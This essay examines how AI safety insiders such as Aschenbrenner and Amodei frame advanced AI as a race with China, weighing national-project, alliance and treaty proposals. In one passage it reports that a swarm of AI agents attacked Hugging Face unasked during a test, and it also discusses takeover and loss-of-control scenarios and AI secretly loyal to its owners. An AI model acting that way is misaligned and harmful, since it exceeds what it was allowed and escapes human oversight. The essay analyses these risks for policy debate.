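# How AI safety insiders have framed AI as a race with China

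## The insiders, the halt advocates and the dispute between them

Since 2024, several people who made their names in AI safety have argued publicly that the United States and its allies must build advanced AI before China does. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed two months earlier, made the best-known statement of this view in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay he self-published online. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, "is a matter of national security, and the United States must win." That October, the physicist Max Tegmark responded to this line of thought in *The Hopium Wars*, writing that if America fights China in such a race, "the only winners will be machines."

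Tegmark belongs to a loose group of halt advocates, who want an enforced international stop to the building of superintelligence. Both they and the insiders think the technology could do harm. Tegmark points out that his opponents also think smarter-than-human machines could take over, and says they differ from him only in expecting to keep control. This slightly understates the disagreement, because Tegmark regards a takeover as the default outcome, while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, denies in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that first principles make it even probable, though he calls it a real risk.

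### The people

Aschenbrenner came to OpenAI through effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement influential among AI safety researchers. According to Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (2025), he co-founded the movement's chapter at Columbia University, worked for a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed, and in 2023 joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far smarter than people.

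OpenAI said it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking, but he says he was fired for raising security concerns. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* (2024), he had written a memo calling the company's defences against theft by foreign actors "egregiously insufficient" and had shown it to board members. He says the alleged leak was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that his security complaints led to his departure, and the public record does not settle the matter. It does show that he was worried about foreign spies while he was still at the lab, before he argued the point publicly. Axios cautioned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that he was "not a disinterested party", because he had also founded an investment firm focused on advanced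 AI.

Amodei is the co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He previously led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI (Willison, 2025). He counts as a safety insider because he presents Anthropic as a safety project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes the company's aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety, a "race to the top." He also makes the argument about American leadership to foreign-policy audiences, as in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

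Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He resigned, according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, because he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI." He refused to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI when he left, and Time reported that this put about $2 million of his equity at risk. He told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on long-term risks had left within several months. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which American and Chinese AI projects race each other.

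"Safety-affiliated insider" is a loose label for these three men. Aschenbrenner no longer works at a lab and makes his living as an investor. Amodei runs a lab, so any rule that slows or speeds the industry affects his business. Kokotajlo risked money to criticise his employer, and he describes a race, which is different from urging one side to win it. None of them speaks for safety researchers in general. Many researchers took Aschenbrenner's essay as a betrayal, according to Goldman; a former OpenAI governance researcher told her that some people very worried about existential risk "basically think he sold out." A finding about one of these men therefore does not carry over to the others, still less to the hundreds of people who study AI safety and have never published anything about China.

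The halt advocates vary too. Tegmark is a professor at MIT, where his research group has worked on AI safety since 2017. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called on laboratories in a 2023 open letter to pause the training of their largest models. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the web forum where much of this argument takes place, and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Nate Soares is its president. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title fairly sums up their position.

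Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to ban superintelligence. Tegmark's plan would also prevent anyone from building it for now, but it starts with each country adopting binding safety standards out of self-interest. Companies could not deploy AGI until they showed that they could control it. The United States and China would then press every other country to adopt the same rules.

Tegmark has since sorted the whole AI safety community into a camp that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" and a camp that does not want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply from within that community, calls the framing counterproductive, and it fits some of the people here badly. Kokotajlo is hard to place in the racing camp. Amodei became harder to place in September 2026, when he called for "pacing", a deliberate slowing of frontier AI development without a stop. Alberto, in *The AI Industry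 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), lists readers' conflicting interpretations of the call, from a marketing ploy before a stock-market listing to the complaint that only stopping the technology entirely would be enough.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has several definitions. Tegmark uses one from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, who defines it as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at human level or above. According to Fortune, OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

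Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" and sets a higher bar for it. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." His definition overlaps with both AGI and superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects AI that can do AI research to move the field quickly from AGI to superintelligence, in what he and others call an intelligence explosion.

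A lead is the time, in months or years, by which one side's best systems are ahead of the other's. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would leave room for caution and a two-month lead would leave none. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Both treat AI capability as a single quantity in which one country is ahead. Bauschard, in *The Race to What?* (2026), objects to this and asks which capabilities a country leads on, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model produces military domination.

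Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI. Export controls are the limits that the United States and its allies put on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. With fewer chips, Chinese companies have less compute, so their models are weaker or arrive later, and the American lead grows. In a passage from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that 404 Media quotes, Amodei says that well-enforced controls will do more than anything else to determine whether the world ends up with one AI power or two.

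Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. In a partial example from July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei acknowledges that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. He worries that a more skilled swarm with the same faulty aims could be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

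### A forecast, a preference and a claim of impossibility

Three claims turn up together in this literature, often within a page of each other, and they need different evidence.

Aschenbrenner tells Americans to plan for "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort," which is a forecast that states will race. Whether he is right depends on Beijing's budgets, its chips and what its leaders believe. Someone who dreads the race, or even expects it to kill everyone, may make the same forecast.

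A preference is the claim that one's own side should win. Aschenbrenner writes, "The free world must prevail." *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports an especially bare version from President Trump, "whoever wins AI wins". Evidence about Chinese budgets cannot establish this claim, because it rests on a judgement about what each government would do with superintelligence and on the assumption that the winner would still control it.

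The insiders also claim that stopping is impossible, but that depends on who would stop. When Amodei writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", he is talking about one side stopping while the other carries on. Halt advocates mostly agree that this would be a poor bargain, which is why they ask for a stop that binds everybody, and his argument doesn't apply to that proposal. Aschenbrenner does argue against a joint stop. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because he expects the temptation to cheat to break any such deal.

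None of these claims implies the next. A government might expect a race and want to win it if it comes, yet still prefer a verified mutual halt. Writers also combine these positions in different ways. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the supposed grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." Tegmark predicts that if the West scales up quickly in order to win, China is virtually certain to do the same, and he uses this as a reason not to start.

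Amodei's position has moved within this scheme. He still wants democracies to keep their lead, and he still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. But his September 2026 plan ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible," which suggests he has not ruled out a workable agreement.

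### The charge

The halt advocates' basic complaint is that the insiders feed the race they say they want to tame. In their account, people with a reputation for caring about safety tell governments and investors that their side must lead. The governments and investors believe them, partly because of that reputation, and provide money and political support. The other side sees this and speeds up, which leaves everyone less time for safety work.

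People outside the halt camp make similar criticisms. A former strategist in the effective altruism community complained to Goldman that Aschenbrenner promotes a story of a race to AGI that "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy." Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI and admired his essay, worries that people in Washington who want acceleration at all costs will use it, even if Aschenbrenner does not want that himself. An angrier unsigned comment beneath *The Hopium Wars* accuses "the good guys" at Anthropic of "pouring gasoline" on a suicidal arms race. Amodei makes a similar accusation in the other direction. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and "self-fulfilling."

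Whether the charge holds depends first on whether Beijing is already racing towards AGI and would do so whatever the insiders wrote. If so, their words change little in China. If not, the charge still needs evidence that their words influence the government in Beijing or Washington. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both defend a lead partly as a way to gain time for caution, so it also matters whether a country or company that was ahead would slow down. Both men have money in the AI industry, so it is fair to ask how far their interests shape their arguments, though they could still be right.

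The dispute rests on a disagreement about which catastrophe is worse or more likely. Another commenter on Tegmark's essay identified the crux as whether loss of control is a greater danger than more or less permanent authoritarianism. People who fear authoritarianism most will accept some risk of losing control of AI to stay ahead of an authoritarian rival, a trade that looks insane to people who fear loss of control most.

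The charge is also ambiguous, because it can be aimed at public argument about China or at the technical work of making models safer inside competing companies. The texts below are evidence about the public argument and show much less about the technical work. That work could speed up the race by making AI easier to sell, even if every safety researcher kept silent about geopolitics.

### The main texts, 2024 to 2026

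- June 2024: Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*, an essay of 165 pages.
- October 2024: Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay in which he proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that gains and uses an AI lead over its rivals.
- October 2024: Tegmark, *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to the entente.
- January 2025: Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close in some respects to the American frontier.
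- April 2025: Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027*, a scenario.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book.
- October 2025: the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short public call for a prohibition, organised by the Future of Life Institute.
- January 2026: Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on risks that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced as a warning to the world.
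- June 2026: Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with a section on securing leadership by democracies.
- September 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his proposal to slow down.

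## The call for a national AGI project

Aschenbrenner makes his case for beating China in two chapters of *Situational Awareness*. In "The Free World Must Prevail", he argues that only a long American lead can stop superintelligence from ending in dictatorship or disaster. In the next chapter, "The Project", he predicts that the federal government will take charge of building superintelligence, probably by 2027 or 2028.

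### From the Gulf War to the Project

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with weapons. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show how much a technological lead matters, he cites the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would be about as large.

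Unlike Iraq, however, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner knows this and speculates about technologies that could defeat them: sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missile launchers, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Milder outcomes are also possible. *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists possibilities ranging from "not much", with competitors soon catching up, to the first AGI project becoming a de facto world government. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on an outcome near the world-government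 end of that range.

He then argued that China could get there first. In June 2024 he rated Chinese language models as at best level with those of second-tier American labs, but he thought China had a clear path to catching up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips. A trillion-dollar computing cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

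He thought the American advantage lay in algorithms, which might soon be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. He also thought lab security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal them. The essentials, he said, could be explained in an hour-long phone call. Spies could also steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and China could use the stolen copy to start its own intelligence explosion.

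Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty because he thinks "breakout" is too easy, meaning that a country could abandon the deal and race to superintelligence before anyone could respond. He draws a comparison with nuclear disarmament. The agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few hundred more would have gained little. In a world without nuclear weapons, a country that built a handful would dominate everyone. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble the second case, because the technology moves fast and a lead of a few months could be decisive. Each government would know that the other had reason to cheat, and would be tempted to do so first.

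At a century of technological progress per decade, a six-month lead is worth about five years of military technology, much less than the coalition's lead over Iraq. To argue that a lead of a few months could be decisive, Aschenbrenner supposes an even faster intelligence explosion, in which the first superintelligent systems cripple an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone has built new hardware. He calls this plausible, but it means his objection to treaties depends on a more extreme scenario than his Gulf War comparison does.

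Having dismissed treaties, Aschenbrenner calls a lead for the democracies "the main—perhaps the only—hope". He expects the US government to step in to secure that lead as abruptly as it responded to Covid, which it ignored in February 2020 before spending trillions within weeks. He considers private labs unsuitable because they can't keep out Chinese intelligence, competition might push them through the intelligence explosion without stopping for safety, and a chief executive with a superintelligence could overthrow the government. In his scenario, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge, and Congress pays for the chips and power.

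He says that his main claim is descriptive, and that the Project will come whether people like it or not. But he also calls it the only sane option and says that starting earlier would be better, so it is fair to read the chapter as a proposal.

### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead partly so that it can slow down without falling behind. He thinks the builders of superintelligence may have to stop for about six months during the intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The United States could stop for six months and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months.

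The United States would use the rest of its lead to negotiate a settlement. Once it was clear that it would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. He models this offer on the Atoms for Peace programme and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. For the closest allies, he prefers the model of the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb.

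Aschenbrenner calls this the only path that anyone has shown to work. But his plan depends on an American head start stopping the country's main rivals, and its head start in nuclear weapons did not stop either of them from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, after spies had passed it secrets from the Manhattan Project, and China tested one in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came after that and mainly bound countries that had no bomb.

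Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear how the plan was supposed to work. They think the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. The United States would also have to want a safety regime once it had superintelligence. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned.

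The timing of the offer is also a problem. Until the United States is clearly winning, China has no particular reason to accept. Once it is, nothing would hold Washington to its promise not to interfere. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with this power would find it hard to resist "the terrible temptation" to use it. He mostly has dictators in mind, but Chinese officials would be right to apply his warning to Americans too.

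### The incentive to strike first

Near the end of the chapter, Aschenbrenner says that, at least initially, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous." He explains in a note that there will be a limited window before the leading country pulls away for good, and that its rivals will want to knock out its computing clusters before then.

The breakout argument also applies to attacks. If an advantage of a few months is tempting enough to make China break a treaty, the prospect of America getting that advantage is frightening enough to make China attack. A longer lead doesn't obviously help, because it gives the country that is behind more time to see what is coming. The six-month safety pause makes matters worse, because the United States would be close to a decisive advantage but not yet have it, and its data centres would still lack the defences that superintelligence was going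 to provide.

Cheating on a treaty has few consequences if nobody notices, whereas bombing the data centres of a nuclear power could get the attacker destroyed, so a government might well be willing to cheat but not to bomb. A lead could therefore be somewhat more secure than a treaty without inspections, as long as an attack would mean bombing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers are already in a condition it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that makes a grab for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The sabotage needn't involve bombs. It would start covertly, with spies reading the developers' messages, and then insiders or hackers would tamper with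 the training data or the model to make it perform poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might not know that anything had happened. If covert sabotage failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling systems and power plants, and after that the buildings.

They apply this to the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Satellites could see the compound, and many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, raise the cost into the hundreds of billions, and allow years for sabotage of the building work. They think China would refuse to wait for an American victory, or for an American accident that killed everyone.

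Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a voluntary moratorium. They argue that militaries want the same capabilities that would trigger the pause, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective. Like Aschenbrenner, they distrust promises, but they expect the threat of sabotage to restrain every side, while he expects one side to win.

It is uncertain whether China would attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might fail, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. They think the danger would rise sharply if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. If they are right, the threat of attack would be weak for years and then become serious during the period when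 Aschenbrenner wants to slow down.

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner says that the government must protect the data centres from sabotage and attack, and according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an essay on a personal blog, he wants nuclear deterrence to cover strikes on them. That might deter missile strikes, but it wouldn't prevent sabotage that made a training run go badly for no clear reason, since no president would threaten nuclear war over that. Against that kind of attack he relies on extreme vetting, constant monitoring and isolated sites. Hendrycks and colleagues think such security could take years, drive away foreign talent and still fail against a superpower.

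*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) presents the security of an American project as a dilemma. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If Chinese spies can get into the project, China keeps pace and the United States gains no lead. If they can't, China can avoid defeat only by force. The paper considers three ways out and finds a problem with each. China might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then the United States has nobody to race against. The United States might hide its project, but the construction, the energy use and the movements of researchers would give it away. Or China might hold off from attacking because it expects to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

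Aschenbrenner would probably reply that there is a middle ground, in which security is good enough to preserve the lead but Beijing stays unsure how far behind it is until the United States can offer the deal. This is possible, but the American government would have to control what Beijing believes, month by month, during the most confusing period in the history of the technology. Aschenbrenner himself describes that period as much messier than this plan requires. In one passage he imagines officials wondering whether to delay a training run by three months for safety when a report arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

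### How tempting is breakout?

Katzke and Futerman also deny that a treaty would be as fragile as Aschenbrenner says. He treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does. They think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too.

They illustrate this with a table of payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table, read in the usual order, swaps these last two payoffs, but the argument only works with the values given here.) With these numbers, a government does better to hold back as long as it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival is doing the same. Inspections could therefore be quite unreliable and still give each government enough confidence to hold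 back.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone is worth 9, a government has reason to hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will too. If it is worth 10 or more, no amount of trust justifies holding back, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. In these terms, the breakout argument is the claim that being the only country with superintelligence is worth more than 10.

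Katzke and Futerman keep the number low because they think the winner of a race would probably not benefit from winning. It might set off a war before it won, or lose control of the AI it had built. They argue that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve so fast that nobody else can keep up, which would also leave researchers the least time to work out how to control it. If AI improved slowly enough to be safe, other countries would have time to catch up, and there would be much less reason to race. Aschenbrenner agrees that the risk is extreme, but his six-month delay suggests he thinks a matter of months might be enough to deal with it, and someone who believes that will value winning more.

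Countries would still need a reason to trust each other. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. A government concerned only with its survival would build it, but would stop if inspections could reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%. The disagreement about treaties is therefore partly about what inspectors can detect. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

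Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can photograph. They also say that inspectors could tell such a project apart from most civilian AI, which seems doubtful. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that some of the world's most powerful corporations are already paying for projects meant to produce superintelligence, and a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its owner is training. Katzke and Futerman admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Aschenbrenner's view that algorithms account for at least half of all progress in AI strengthens this concern. But he also expects the decisive clusters to draw 100 gigawatts, which would make them very hard to build in secret.

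His own settlement would need inspectors too, because it asks China to give up building superintelligence. He could reply that once the United States is far ahead, a Chinese crash programme would no longer threaten it, just as a few extra warheads would not have upset the balance of the 1980s. That reply is fair and follows from his distinction between stable and unstable disarmament, but it applies only after America has won. Before then, the breakout argument is a good reason to reject a treaty that rests on promises, but a much weaker reason to reject one with inspections, an option he doesn't discuss in these chapters.

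### One project or several

Even if the United States should try to lead, it could still leave the work to several companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) carefully examines what merging them would do and concludes that nobody should be confident either way. The group's best guess is that a merger would be "probably net bad", because it would concentrate too much power.

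There is a decent case for merging the Western labs' AGI efforts into one project. The labs would stop racing each other, and pooling their chips might lengthen the lead over China, which would leave more time for a pause. One project is easier to guard than several, and the government would bring its own security experts. Fewer projects also means fewer chances that somebody builds a system that escapes control.

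But China would react. Forethought thinks it might merge its own efforts, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan, where many of the chips are made, and the lead might end up no longer than before. The group also identifies a basic problem with Aschenbrenner's plan. If the government creates a project to beat China, its leaders may find it politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead, because everyone has been told that the goal is to win.

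Merging the AI companies would also create a danger at home. Rival companies have the expertise to notice if one of them is building AI that is secretly loyal to its owners, and a merger would remove those rivals. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI that could overpower China's army could also overpower everybody else in America, and that the few people in charge of it would be well placed to stage a coup.

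Aschenbrenner replies that private companies are worse. He trusts laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders more than he trusts the boards of technology companies, and he notes that special governance arrangements at an AI lab collapsed when first tested. He wants Congress involved and suggests Senate confirmation for the Project's senior officials, whereas even the vice-president did not know about the original Manhattan Project. Forethought doubts that such checks would hold, because a project with that much power could ignore them more easily than it could ignore competitors.

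They also disagree about regulation. Forethought thinks the government could regulate several labs well enough to prevent the worst of the racing between them. Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to be more like fighting a war, with the situation changing every week, and he thinks a regulator would be hopelessly slow. Forethought's preference also reflects its estimate of the risk. Its researchers put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and they say that someone who thought it much higher might reasonably accept more concentrated power.

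The two sides disagree about whether a single project is inevitable partly because they mean different things by it. Forethought says that rising costs need not leave only one developer, since two can survive wherever revenues are more than double the cost of training. It adds that the government could get involved through defence contracts without merging the labs. Aschenbrenner would accept such contracts as a form of the Project, and compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. But if ordinary defence contracting counts, his claim that "The Project is inevitable" is almost certain to come true and not very interesting. The claim would be bold if it required the labs to merge, but the comparison with Boeing wouldn't support it, because Boeing has competitors.

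### The forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner gave dates for his predictions, so they can be checked. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, a prediction that Axios highlighted. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, the Project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

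The technical part of Aschenbrenner's argument has held up fairly well so far. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected within two months that the 2027 date rested on assumptions needing more scrutiny. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had become crucial to building AI, and that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle had arguably begun. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined estimate gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly every task by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's view than to the survey's.

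The political part has done worse. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in November 2024, but as of October 2026 there is no public sign that the government has started one, and the leading labs are still separate companies. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Aschenbrenner warned that unless the labs sharply tightened their security, they would leak their key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. He also called the controls on chip exports "a huge deal", and the US government has since loosened them several times, allowing Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions.

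Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to change minds. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was that kind of event, although it did far less damage than he had in mind, and it didn't lead to the Project. In September the Trump administration was still citing the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. It is too early to say that he was wrong, because his forecast runs to the end of 2028 and he predicted that the government would be late and clumsy.

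## The call for an alliance of democracies to lead in AI

Amodei also wants a decisive lead over China, but he would have a coalition of countries achieve it instead of a single national project. He first described this coalition in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do, and called the strategy an "entente". He and his company have restated it at least six times since, and the versions differ enough that a criticism of one may not apply to another.

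### The stick and the carrot

In the passage that Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars*, the coalition first gains a lead by scaling up its AI quickly, securing its own supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to them. It then uses its lead to achieve military superiority (the stick) and to offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. The holdouts become isolated, and eventually even the worst of them would do better to accept the offer and "give up competing with democracies".

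Amodei says this could lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, and for a while liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both compare their offers to Atoms for Peace, but Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Amodei's coalition exists partly to promote democracy, so the Chinese Communist Party would find his offer harder to accept. They also want the lead for different purposes. Aschenbrenner would use some of it for a safety pause, while Amodei does not mention slowing down in the entente passage.

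Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had made a similar case in the Washington Post in July 2024, in an article called "Who will control the future of AI?" He said there were only two possible futures, one in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian states use it to entrench their power. He called for better security at the labs, far more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model.

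Altman wrote less about military power than Amodei did, and he said the United States would have to keep talking to China. But he claimed there are only two options, which leaves out the halt advocates' proposal for a stop that binds both sides.

### Chips

Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025) advised the new administration on how to put the entente into practice. Matt Pottinger had been Trump's deputy national security adviser. Their Wall Street Journal article is mainly about a loophole China was exploiting by using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still buy advanced American chips. Amodei and Pottinger wanted those countries to get the chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. The largest data centres would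 stay in the United States and its closest partners.

Amodei and Pottinger rejected the objection that these countries would buy Chinese chips instead. They said that Huawei's best chips were much worse than Nvidia's and that there was no noteworthy cluster of them outside China.

The entente was eventually supposed to win over adversaries, but the article offers American chips, on American terms, to the countries in between, and offers China nothing. It also doesn't mention loss of control. The closest it comes is its call for the government to assess the national-security threats that AI systems pose.

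Later that month DeepSeek released its R1 model, and Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* to argue that cheap Chinese models did not weaken the case for the controls. Suppose a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks, and a $100 million run produces one that solves 60%. If a new technique halves the cost of training, a company could have the 40% model for $5 million. Amodei says companies instead spend as much as before, or more, to train a better model, because a smarter model is worth so much. So efficient techniques do not reduce the demand for chips, and a country short of chips stays behind even if it invents the techniques itself.

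He expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, there would be two AI powers, and he thought China might then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

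Amodei adds in a footnote that he does not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, only to stop it from gaining military dominance. The scientific and medical benefits seem hard to separate from the military ones, since the Wall Street Journal article gives designing weapons and curing diseases as examples of what the same system could do. A coalition could sell China the medicines but could not safely sell it the model used to develop them.

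In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are majority-owned from China from using its Claude models, wherever they operate. Its representative told the Senate that the company regretted the loss to well-meaning Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers, and he blamed their government for it.

### A lead of 12 to 24 months

In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) that "the race is ours to lose" and urged them to keep "as large of a lead as possible." He wanted the government to block sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, tighten allied controls on chipmaking equipment, and stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips or using American models over the internet.

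Chhabra said that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence, only dominance. If he is right, no bargain with it is possible, and he didn't suggest one. He proposed that allies agree on voluntary standards for "trusted AI", under which developers would test their models before release and publish the results. He expected the standards to make allied countries prefer American models. When he mentioned misaligned behaviour, he listed it among the risks of Chinese models. This was a selective account of the danger, because Anthropic has always said that misalignment could affect anybody's AI, including its own.

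Anthropic was still asking for oversight of American AI. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, reported that in March 2025 the company asked the White House to oversee national-security testing of models and to tighten the chip controls.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the fullest statement of the case. It estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and says that with the right policies America could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. The policies are mostly Chhabra's, with more emphasis on preventing distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese labs have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models.

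Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at the range, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. The paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In 2025, Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, a country with an eleventh of the compute would have to wait about 21 months before it could train today's best American model. Growth in China's own chip production would shorten the wait, and trouble getting better hardware would lengthen it. So the range is plausible if the controls work as well as the estimate assumes. Even at the top of the range, America's lead would be shorter than the three-year lead that Amodei compares to Marines fighting swordsmen.

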